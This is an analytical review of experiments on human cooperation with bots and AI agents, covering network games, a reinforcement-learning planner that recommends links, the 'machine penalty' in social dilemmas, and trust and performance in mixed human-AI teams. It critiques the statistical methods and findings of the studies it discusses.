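The links never changed in the colour and sharing games, but in a 2020 experiment Shirado and Christakis used bots to change them. In that experiment, 1,024 people played in 64 networks of 16. Each player had to cooperate with all of their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost the player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each of the 30 rounds, about 6 of the 120 possible pairs of people got a chance to make or break a link.

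In most of the conditions with bots, each person also had a link to one bot, and the bots had no links to each other. Half of the members were therefore agents, but only about 31% of the initial links were human-agent and none were agent-agent. The bots always cooperated, except for some that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the person's last move. Some bots also offered people extra chances to change their links to other people, and people could refuse these offers.

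| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Making or breaking links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Breaking links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, without offering any changes to links, did not stop the decline.

The increase in cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% is the best-known result, but the random offers may be more informative. They brought the final level to 68.1%, compared with 36.4% without bots, about three quarters of the best strategy's improvement. Extra chances to change partners seem to account for much of this gain, because people can use them to leave defectors without a bot pointing out whom to leave. The best condition also started lowest, below an average of 68.2% across conditions, so part of its rise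 may be a return to normal. With eight networks per condition, chance could account for a fair amount of any single difference.

Introducing people to cooperators failed because defectors got introductions too, which left cooperators with more neighbours who exploited them. In this game, people cooperated less when they had more neighbours, and more when a larger number or share of those neighbours cooperated. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* suggests one reason larger neighbourhoods might reduce cooperation, which is that people in larger groups feel their own contribution matters less. Breaking a link to a defector leaves a person with fewer neighbours and a larger share of cooperators among them. It also let cooperators form clusters, where they gradually came to earn more than defectors.

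In a second experiment, a single bot that could change its strategy raised cooperation significantly compared with having no bots. It had five links, about as many as an average person. It cut links to neighbours who defected and formed links with people who had cooperated. If a cooperating neighbour was linked to a defector, the bot suggested breaking that link. If all of that neighbour's neighbours cooperated, the bot introduced the neighbour to another cooperator. In later rounds more than half of the bot's actions were introductions, which had worked so badly when bots made them from the start. The bot also moved to the edge of the network over time, so it didn't need a central position to succeed.

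### A planner that learned which links to recommend

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used nearly the same game, with 16 people and the same payoffs but 15 rounds. Instead of writing rules for bots, they trained a neural network to recommend links. Unlike the bots, this "planner" didn't play as a member of the group. Its inputs were the whole network and everyone's last choice, and people could reject its recommendations.

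The planner learned by trial and error over up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, which the researchers had fitted to data from real players. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its disposition, how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated.

With real people, cooperation started at about 70% on average. It ended at 42.8% when the network never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations and 77.7% with the trained planner.

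The planner almost always recommended forming links between two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game it also recommended many links between cooperators and defectors, but later it more often recommended breaking them. Cooperators ended up in the network's densely connected core, making up 97% of its members. Defectors were mostly at the edge with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

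The 2020 bots isolated defectors from cooperators, while the planner mainly isolated defectors from each other. In the 2020 experiment, too, people were most likely to cooperate in small neighbourhoods full of cooperators, so the planner may have used the same tendency more effectively.

The incentives also differed. Under the planner, defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average. If people copied whoever earned more, as in the models of mixed populations, cooperation should have fallen. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity probably helped prevent this.

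Trained policies are often hard to interpret, so the researchers turned this one into a simple rule and tested it on 14 new groups. The rule used only the round number and whether each player had cooperated. It recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. The rule worked about as well as the trained planner. The researchers also used two other planners to test whether people cooperated simply because they had more links. One created about as many links as the trained planner but ignored people's choices, and the other created as many as possible. Cooperation fell under both, especially the second.

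In the closest test to a replication, McKee and colleagues also tried a planner modelled on the 2020 bots. It recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors first, then linking cooperators to each other. Cooperation fell to 61.2%, but had risen to 79.4% with the 2020 bots. The 2020 bots were also players who cooperated every round, and their games lasted twice as long, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that isolating defectors works less reliably than the 2020 result implies.

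Newer work on planners has returned to simulation. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to divide resources across a network, but its simulated people follow an imitation rule rather than a model fitted to real players' behaviour.

### Larger networks and language-model agents

In their review, Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that cooperative bots work best when they are spread out in networks where everyone has a similar number of links, and at the hubs in networks where a few members have most of the links. This is plausible, but the advice about hubs rests partly on simulations, and following it requires someone who can choose where the bots go, as experimenters can. An agent on a real platform has to attract its links. Tsvetkova and colleagues also report that Twitter bots are less connected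 than people and target well-connected humans from the edge of the network.

Network size is another obstacle, because three bots can take part in 40% of the links among 20 people but not among 20,000. Shirado and colleagues warn that a purely stingy bot may have no suitable position in a larger, more complex network. The games also lasted only minutes, so people had little time to work out what the bots were doing and exploit it.

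Most of the agents in these experiments followed a few fixed rules, and language-model agents may respond differently to their position. People tend to cooperate more in fixed networks than in groups where anyone can meet anyone. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to cooperate less in fixed networks. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that, in a search task on networks, agents copied their neighbours much more than people did and searched far less varied places. Shorter paths between members raised total earnings for one version of the language-model agents, as they do for people, but not for the default version, which started almost every game at the centre of the search area. Shorter paths did not raise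 earnings in the final round for either version.

A model can also match people as a group without matching them as individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine models with people in a large prisoner's dilemma on a network. The selected model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but did not consistently match finer details of behaviour. This is a serious gap for questions about placement, because the effect of one agent at a hub depends on what that agent does, not on the group's average behaviour.

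The colour game suggests that the amount of randomness would matter too. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) found that language models were more volatile than people in a game where everyone had the same goal. A volatile agent at a hub might free a group from deadlocks, or have the same effect as the bots with 30% randomness. In *LoopBench* (2025), language-model agents do a similar colouring task using only information about their neighbours and notes from earlier rounds, but the networks contain no people.

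*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the network position where a language-model agent has the most influence, or is easiest to influence, depends on whether agents respond to the number or the fraction of their contacts who have done something. Suppose three of a hub's ten contacts have adopted a new behavior, and so have two of the three contacts of an agent at the network's edge. The hub is more likely to adopt the behavior next if agents respond to the number, but the edge agent is more likely to if they respond to the fraction.

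## Experiments that separate an agent's label from its behaviour

Most of the network experiments did not tell participants which players were bots, so attitudes to machines had little chance to affect the results. People often cooperate less when told that a partner is a machine, a pattern called the machine penalty. This penalty is the strongest evidence for the attitude explanation, as long as the partner behaves the same way whether it is labelled a human or a machine.

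### True and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play the prisoner's dilemma with one partner for at least 50 rounds. About half played with another person, and the rest played with S++, an algorithm that learns during the game which strategies work. In each group, some people were told truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and the others were told the opposite.

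People cooperated slightly more with the S++ algorithm than with human partners, 46% compared with 41%. But labelling a partner as a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled the algorithm's advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second, among people whose partners had made the same first move, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high if the label was "human", and in the third round they were about 1.5 times as high. People seem to have been nearly as willing to start cooperating with a bot as with a human, but less willing to continue.

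These early rounds are also the best evidence that the label itself matters, because some of the gap in later rounds may come from the algorithm's response to how people treated it. S++ lowers its expectations when a partner defects, and then becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when people knew it was a bot.

The researchers also told 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot like a human. These people cooperated no more than those who did not get this advice.

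### Exploitation without distrust

The penalty may arise because people expect machines to be selfish. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine experiments, mostly with games that people played only once. The agents copied choices that people typically made, so they were no more selfish than human partners.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The table shows how often people cooperated in this and four other games:

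| Decision | With a human | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (mutual defection is the worst result for both) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt (defecting against a cooperator doesn't pay) | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, repaying a partner's kindness | 43% | 22% |

People expected agents to be about as cooperative as humans. In the trust game, 79% of second players expected a human first player to cooperate, and 83% expected an agent to. First players were about as willing to depend on an agent (78%) as on a person (74%), so trust measured by behaviour was as high for agents as for people. But people were more willing to take advantage of an agent's trust. Those who exploited a kind partner in the reciprocity game also felt less guilty if the partner was an agent.

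The stag hunt supports this interpretation. Exploiting a cooperator has no benefit in that game, since defecting earns 50 points instead of 100, and the gap was not significant. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are weaker than they look because they come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would have put both p-values just above 0.05. The trust game result is large enough to be significant under either test.

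People may feel less guilty about exploiting an agent because it can't enjoy money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that more than 160 earlier studies differed greatly in what they did with the machine's earnings and what they told participants about them. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared more about a machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew a person would receive the money. The machine penalty may therefore come partly from a belief that nobody gets hurt. This belief probably doesn't explain the whole penalty, since Karpus and colleagues still found exploitation in the trust game when the agent earned money for an institution.

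An agent's behaviour can also make up for its label. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was human. Language-model agents designed to act fairly got as much cooperation as people did, while selfish agents and agents that always cooperated got less. The label may still have mattered, because fair agents may have been better than people at encouraging cooperation and lost that advantage to the label, as S++ did.

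The penalty is common but not universal. Researchers cite *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a systematic review and meta-analysis, as evidence that people tend to be less generous and cooperative towards AI. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the penalty as clearest in games that people play once without communicating. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found it in the United States and not in Japan, where people cooperated equally with agents and humans. Most of the large experiments have used American participants, so the penalty may be less general than their results suggest.

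### Groups in which every partner is a "machine"

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) looked for the penalty in groups. They had 1,988 people play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. All the players were human, but in some groups the researchers told everyone that their three partners were machines.

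The researchers also varied what players could see and do. In some groups, players could pay 4 tokens to give another player 12 or take 12 away. The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought their partners were machines:

| What players could see and do | Gap in tokens, out of 20 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
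| See each contribution and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and give punishments | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and give either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions but did not narrow the gap. When both were available, the gap was no longer detectable. Having both rather than just one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought their partners were machines, and lowered them by 1 token, though not significantly, among people who knew their partners were human.

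This may be because people tested how much they could get away with. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines contributed less in the next round. This drop disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though players used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

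Every partner was human, so a machine's odd behaviour can't explain the gap. The labels could still change behaviour indirectly. People who thought their partners were machines gave less, and their partners, seeing a smaller total, may have given less in response. The researchers also recruited people for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment.

The most important result for mixed groups comes from an exploratory part of the study. In some groups where players saw only totals, the researchers told players that just one or two of their three partners were machines. These players contributed as much as those who thought all their partners were human.

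### One bot among three people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 participants play ten rounds in groups of three people and one scripted bot. They labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Combining the two labels with the three strategies gave six conditions.

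Every player received 100 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied the common pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members, so a player who gave one token got 0.375 back, a net loss of 0.625, while the other three gained 1.125 between them. If everyone gave everything, each member would end the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody gave anything. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings but not who had given what.

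People gave 40–50 tokens at first and 30–40 by the end, under both labels. In a regression, a person gave 0.28 tokens more for each extra token they had given in the previous round, and 0.14 more for each extra token the others had given on average. The label had no significant effect (p = 0.74), and it didn't change how strongly people responded to the others. It also made no detectable difference to how people treated a partner in a later prisoner's dilemma.

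In the questionnaires, people also rated their groups as about equally trustworthy, fair and cohesive under both labels, although those with an AI-labelled member felt slightly less pressure to do what the group expected. They saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate, but this apparently didn't stop them from contributing.

A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small. Mutzner and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size. They chose 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player received. The estimated effect of the AI label was −0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Since the whole interval lies within 5 tokens of zero, the two labels are equivalent by this test.

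### How much the equivalence test rules out

The researchers didn't preregister the equivalence test or the 5-token limit. They had planned to base the sample size on the effects in a pilot study, but those effects were so close to zero that a power calculation would have required an unrealistically large sample. They did preregister the prediction that the AI label would reduce cooperation, so they were not looking for a null result.

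The interval is probably also too narrow, because the regression accounts for repeated choices by the same person but not for group members responding to each other's contributions. With 236 people, each condition had about 39 participants but only about 13 groups. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.2 between group members would widen the interval to about −4.4 to 3.6 tokens, which is still within the limit. A correlation of 0.5 would extend it just past −5.

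The test also seems to use the regression's estimate, which leaves out part of any label effect because it compares people whose groups had contributed the same amounts in the previous round. If the AI label made everyone give 3 tokens less than they otherwise would, they would give even less in the next round, because they and the other two people had given less in the previous one. With the regression's figures, the total reduction would settle at 3/(1 − 0.28 − 0.14 × 2/3), or about 4.8 tokens. By the same calculation, the interval's lower end of −3.75 becomes about −6.

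Forty-four people (18.6%) doubted the description of their group. Excluding them raised the regression coefficient for the human label from 1.09 to 3.05 tokens, but it was still far from significant (p = 0.40).

People also contributed about the same amount whether the bot gave everything or nothing, even though each person earned 37.5 more tokens per round with the bot that gave everything. The regression may hide some of the bot's effect because it adjusts for what the others gave, presumably including the bot, but the unadjusted averages were also close. If people hardly responded to what the bot did, it's less surprising that they didn't respond to its label. The experiment therefore gives little support to the behaviour explanation either.

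Despite these problems, the result is informative. Makovi and colleagues found a gap of 12–20 tokens out of 100 when players saw only totals, and an effect that large would almost certainly have shown up here.

### Following a crowd of bots

Labels also had little effect in a much larger experiment on herding, the tendency to follow the majority. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people in the UK play 11 rounds against 20 scripted bots. They described these opponents as "bots" to about half of the participants and as "players" to the rest.

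In each round, everyone chose between options the researchers call cooperating and defecting. If a fraction f of the bots cooperated, a participant earned 4 + 2f points per bot by cooperating and 10f by defecting. These are equal when f is one half, so a participant earned more by choosing whatever the minority of bots chose. The share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90% over the game, regardless of what the participant did.

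The label changed people's beliefs about their opponents but had little effect on their choices. Participants who knew about the bots were more likely to think that their opponents chose at random or followed some other strategy, which shows that they had noticed the label. Yet their cooperation rate differed by only about one percentage point from that of participants who didn't know.

Verginer and colleagues classified 30% of participants as herders because they cooperated more often after most bots had started cooperating. That figure is weak evidence of herding, because someone who tossed a coin in every round would meet this definition about 38% of the time, with five rounds before the switch and five after. Random choices would also make a label effect harder to detect.

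The experiment is also a poor test of the machine penalty, because the word "players" doesn't rule out bots and participants couldn't exploit a particular opponent or repay its kindness. However, it does suggest that people who are told about bots may still respond to what a crowd appears to be doing.

### Seeing who did what

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that labels matter when people can see what each member gives, but matter less when they see only the group's total. If the total falls, nobody can tell whether the AI or a person gave less.

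*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed data from 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some as AI. Players saw the others' labels and offers but did not know their own label, so being labelled AI couldn't directly change how they played.

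In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human (73p compared with 88p per round). They were slightly less likely to be included in the final deal, but most of the gap came from getting less when they were included. The gap was about as large when the researchers described the AI as acting for a person, which suggests that a human beneficiary doesn't always remove the penalty.

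However, this game differs from the public goods game in what players can see and in whether they can give less to the AI alone. A bargainer can offer the AI less and keep the difference or give it to someone else, but a contributor to a common pot can't withhold money from the AI without also withholding it from the people in the group.

Makovi and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test because it varied visibility within one game. Together with Mutzner and colleagues' results, it covers three of the four relevant combinations:

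| Partners labelled as machines | Players see only totals | Players see each contribution |
|---|---|---|
| One or two of three | No gap detected | Not tested |
| All three | Clear gap | Clear gap |

The bottom row shows that hiding individual contributions isn't enough to remove the penalty. This doesn't refute the idea, because a player whose partners are all "machines" can subtract their own contribution from the total to work out what the machines gave. Totals hide the machines' behaviour only when the group includes other people.

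The left-hand column suggests that having other people in the group matters, and Mutzner and colleagues propose that a human majority may protect against the penalty. This can't be true in general, because the gap in the bargaining results was almost twice as large when most players were labelled human (22p) as when most were labelled AI (12p).

A simpler possibility is that people care about who benefits. When one of three partners is an AI, two thirds of what a contribution gives to others goes to people, compared with none when all three are AIs. If the penalty is proportional to the machines' share of the benefit, the gap of 12–20 tokens out of 100 should shrink to about 4–7 with one AI. Mutzner and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size, and so could the exploratory groups.

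The participants differed too. Makovi and colleagues recruited only in the United States, while 15% of Mutzner and colleagues' participants were American and 36% were South African. Since the penalty varies between countries, this may explain some of the difference in results.

A direct test would put three people and one bot in each group and vary both the bot's label and whether players see individual contributions. The bot would follow the same rule in all four conditions, preferably one that resembles an average person's behaviour. If the label's effect depends on visibility, the label should reduce contributions only when players can see who gave what. If contributions depend mainly on who benefits, the label should make little difference in either case.

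No experiment seems to have done this, although Mutzner and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of feedback. Judging by the variation in their data, and assuming a correlation of 0.2 between group members, such an experiment would need about 250 groups, or 760 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-token difference between the two label gaps. Adding a condition in which players can send tokens to particular members would show whether the penalty returns when they can leave out the machine without hurting anyone else.

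## Trust and performance in small teams with different numbers of agents

People in the label experiments mostly decided how much money to give or keep. Members of a working team have to share information, divide up the work and avoid getting in each other's way, so team researchers also study whether members trust one another, feel that they belong and understand the task in the same way, and whether the team performs well. A team can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

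### What the studies measure

Researchers often divide trust in a teammate into cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that the teammate is competent and reliable, while affective trust is faith in the teammate's good intentions and grows out of emotional ties. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. Team trust is a rating of the whole team rather than of one member.

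Team identification is the feeling that "this is my team", and researchers also measure it with questionnaires. Shared understanding is harder to measure. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes shared mental models as common knowledge about the equipment, the task and the other members, which lets people predict what their teammates will do. Researchers can test members separately and compare their answers. Asking members how well they understand each other is easier, but it measures perceived team cognition, which may be inaccurate.

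In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, each team had two people and one agent that suggested where to place pins. Making the agent more reliable or more transparent raised the trust people reported in questionnaires by about the same amount, but neither significantly affected how many of its pins they accepted. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams picked up an AI assistant's vocabulary even when they distrusted it, knew it was unhelpful and didn't consider it a real member. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024), a version of the same work, argues that such shared wording also affects what a team pays attention to and how close its members feel.

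A team's performance also depends on the agent's skill, so a good agent can raise the team's score even if nobody trusts it. Only people fill in the trust questionnaires, so in a team of one person and two agents, the team's trust score reflects one person's opinion.

### More agents, higher scores

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese et al., 2021) compared three-member teams with zero to three agents in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation. All-human teams had the lowest scores and were the worst at keeping track of the situation. Mixed teams did better, and all-agent teams did best. Yet mixed teams rated their team cognition 58% lower than all-human teams did, and these ratings did not predict performance.

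The scores don't show that the mixed teams worked together well. Since all-agent teams came first, the agents were probably better at the task than the people, and each one would add to the score whatever it did to teamwork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person contributes 10 points and each agent 14, and that every human-agent pair costs the team 1 point through misunderstandings:

| Team of three | Points from members | Human-agent pairs | Final score |
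|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 humans, 1 agent | 34 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 human, 2 agents | 38 | 2 | 36 |
| 3 agents | 42 | 0 | 42 |

Mixed teams beat the all-human team here too, although only mixed teams lose points because of poor teamwork. A member of a mixed team who reported weak shared understanding would be right, even though the team would still beat the all-human team.

This could also explain why perceived team cognition didn't predict performance. If agents raise teams' scores but lower their ratings of team cognition, pooling all the teams can hide a real benefit of shared understanding. It would be better to compare teams with the same make-up and test whether those whose members report a stronger shared understanding perform better.

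The two mixed teams have the same number of human-agent pairs, but going from one agent to two replaces the only human-human pair with an agent-agent pair. It also replaces a weaker player with a stronger one, so a higher score would be weak evidence that the change in pairs helped.

An agent's individual skill may matter less when team members depend more on each other. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes a drone operations experiment in which all-human teams were more efficient than mixed teams because they coordinated better.

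### A stronger player that weakened its team

Measuring an agent's effect on teamwork requires knowing how well each player performs alone. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had this information in *Super Mario Meets AI*, a study of a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Kogut told Harvard Business Review (2024) that 110 teams of two people played 12 rounds. Two teams at a time shared a screen and formed a "firm", whose four players had to avoid crashing into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in computer player, presumably a scripted bot, replaced one person in some teams.

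Playing alone, the bot collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people averaged 6.4. Based on the sum of these solo scores, replacing a person with the bot would raise a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9, or by about 9%. However, teams with a bot collected 8% less than unchanged teams in their first round together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, teams with a bot collected about 4% less, or three fewer ingredients per team.

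According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, people with a bot on their team became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into their teammates more. In surveys, 84% preferred human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. Kogut thinks bots make a team less sociable, which lowers motivation, effort and trust.

The timing doesn't fit the attitude explanation very well. People became more suspicious of the bots after playing with them, but their teams caught up with the unchanged teams by the final round. Distrust may have made the early rounds worse, but it seems more likely that people needed a few minutes to learn how the bot moved, which favours the behaviour explanation.

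Some of the drop may also come from adding a newcomer rather than from AI, since any newcomer disrupts a team's routine and the 8% figure compares teams that got a bot with teams that kept both members. According to an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also brought in new human players at random. Comparing teams that got a bot with teams that got a new human is the fairer test.

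All-human teams that shared a screen with a mixed team also got worse. In the first round after the change, they contributed as much to their firm's loss as the mixed teams did, so an experiment that recorded only the mixed teams would have missed half of it. Because the all-human teams had no new teammate, their problems must have come from sharing the screen with the bot or its struggling partner.

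The effect also depended on the players' skill. Teams of weaker players lost the most, while teams of the most skilled players collected slightly more with a bot than without one.

Medical Xpress (2023) reports that teams of two people beat mixed teams at a computer game like Pong, even though researchers at the University of Newcastle had matched the AI player's ability to that of the people. People seemed to have a better sense of what their partner would do and adjusted to it.

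### Trust in pairs and in teams of three

Players of the Nintendo game knew the bot was a machine, and it also behaved like one, so the effects of its label and its behaviour cannot be separated. In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) kept behaviour as similar as possible by having people play the AI. In their first experiment, 247 pairs recruited from a German university designed a fitness app by text chat. One member was the designer and the other the software developer, and each knew facts that the other needed. In some pairs, the developer posed as an AI, and the designer believed the developer was one. All the developers, including those in openly human pairs, had practised writing like a chatbot, for example by sticking to facts and avoiding emotions.

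The designers' average ratings after the last round, and their teams' performance, were:

| | Developer presented as AI | Developer presented as human |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Affective trust (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Team trust (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Team identification | 4.66 | 5.23 |
| Team performance | 13.82 | 13.91 |

Only the differences in cognitive trust and team identification were statistically significant. The pairs performed almost equally well whether or not the designer thought the partner was a machine.

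Some of these results are weakly supported. According to the main analysis, designers found an "AI" developer less trustworthy and therefore trusted it less. But the confidence interval for that effect only just excludes zero (−0.261 to −0.004), and the paper's correlation table shows almost no relation between team type and perceived trustworthiness (0.01). In the same table, team trust is significantly lower with an AI but identification isn't, which is the reverse of the comparison above. Cognitive trust is lower with an AI in both analyses, so that result is the most reliable of these.

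Developers who played the AI reported less trust in their designer than other developers did (3.57 against 3.85) and less similarity to the designer. They knew the designer was always a person, so distrust of machines can't explain the difference. The designers may have treated a supposed AI more coldly, or playing a machine may have made the developers feel detached.

In the second experiment, 106 teams of three did the same task, with a marketing expert as the extra member. In some teams, one member played an AI. This time Georganta and Ulfert found no difference in trust between these teams and those in which nobody played an AI. Hedrih (2024) reports in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* that performance did not differ either.

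These two experiments aren't enough to establish the headline's claim that a larger team protects trust. The claim is plausible, because a person in a team of three has a human colleague as well as the AI, and AIs make up a third of the team instead of half. But a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two effects differ. The second experiment also had fewer than half as many teams, which makes its estimates roughly one and a half times as uncertain if everything else is equal. A proper test would assign people at random to pairs or threes and compare the two trust gaps directly.

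A similar experiment did find lower identification in teams of three. In *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, 67 pairs of people worked together for 20 minutes, then for another 20 with a third member, either a human or an AI. According to a summary by RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, members of teams with an AI felt less cohesion and identified less with their team, and they identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or admit a mistake, did not differ. Having a human colleague therefore doesn't always prevent a loss of identification, at least when the AI joins a pair that has already worked together.

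Studies also differ on which kind of trust is lower for AI teammates. In Georganta and Ulfert's *My colleague is an AI!* (2024), 127 people imagined that a new data analyst, either human or AI, was joining their five-member team. Affective trust was lower for the AI but cognitive trust was not, whereas in the chat experiment cognitive trust was lower and affective trust was not. People who only read a profile can judge an AI's stated abilities but have no relationship with it, which may explain the lower affective trust. The two kinds may also be hard to separate, since the chat experiment's example of a cognitive item, about freely sharing "ideas, feelings, and hopes", sounds affective. *My colleague is an AI!* found no difference in "trust behaviours", but these were choices in a hypothetical scenario rather than real reliance on a teammate.

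### What the agent knows and how reliable it is

Teams with the same number of agents can differ greatly. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 teams a hidden-profile task, in which the best choice is clear only if members pool what they know. Suppose three colleagues are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same two points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different point in favour of the second. Each person therefore knows more points in favour of the first candidate, but together they know three in favour of the second and only two in favour of the first. Groups often make the wrong choice in such tasks because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

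Some teams were all human, and others included an agent based on ChatGPT. When the agent held the relevant information in one place, its teams made more accurate decisions than all-human teams. When its information was lopsided, as the people's was, its teams did no better than all-human ones. People trusted the well-informed agent and mistrusted the other. This isn't quite a fair comparison of people and agents, because teams with a well-informed agent started with their facts already gathered. But it shows that whether a team benefits from one agent can depend on what that agent knows, so counting the members isn't enough to predict the benefit.

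Chung and colleagues varied agent reliability in teams of two humans and two agents, the composition missing from Hughes and Habli's survey. In 30 teams, the people searched for blocks of a target colour and told the agents, which were scripted bots, to fetch them. Both agents were 100% reliable in one condition and 50% reliable in another, while the mixed condition had one of each. After every trial, people rated their trust in each teammate and in the team.

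Teams finished faster when their members trusted the team more, agreed more in their trust ratings and communicated in similar ways. Trust may have made them faster, but unreliable agents could also explain the link between trust and speed, since they would both slow a team down and lower its trust. Comparing teams whose agents are equally reliable would help separate these explanations. In the mixed condition, two people may disagree about trust because they have dealt mostly with different agents. The trust propagation model suggests that talking would bring their levels of trust closer together.

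Every team in this experiment had two humans and two agents, so it can't show the effect of changing those numbers. It also isn't a good test of a faultline, because the agents only carried out commands and people may see such agents more as equipment than as a rival group.

### Supportive and contrarian agents

The largest of these experiments, *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), put 905 people in groups of three that included zero, one or two language-model agents, without telling them that a teammate might be an AI. Everyone in the chat, human or agent, used the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Each group talked for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for survival in the cold, deciding what a self-driving car should do in a deadly dilemma, or inventing a film plot. People also did the task alone before and after.

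Supportive agents encouraged others and looked for agreement. Contrarian agents questioned assumptions and disagreed, but were supposed to stay constructive. Every 25 seconds or so, an agent had a 50% chance of sending a message.

People could hardly tell the agents from the humans. When asked afterwards, they identified 31% of the agents as AI, but also called 28% of the humans AI. Attitudes towards teammates known to be AI therefore had little opportunity to affect the results, though the many false alarms show that plenty of people had suspicions by the time they answered.

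The table shows differences from all-human groups in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that were still significant after a correction for the number of tests:

| Outcome | 1 supportive agent | 1 contrarian agent | 2 contrarian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 | −0.67* | −0.88* |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59* | −0.86* | not significant |
| Satisfaction with teamwork | not significant | −0.41 | −0.45 |

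Groups with two supportive agents did not differ significantly from all-human groups on any of the three measures.

In teams with one agent, replacing a supportive agent with a contrarian one lowered psychological safety by about 0.8 standard deviations and the quality of the discussion by about 1.4. The number of agents mattered much less than their manner. Two contrarian agents lowered safety by 0.2 standard deviations more than one did, which is well within the margin of error, and satisfaction was nearly the same. Two supportive agents did not make people feel less safe, which suggests that being outnumbered by agents is not harmful in itself.

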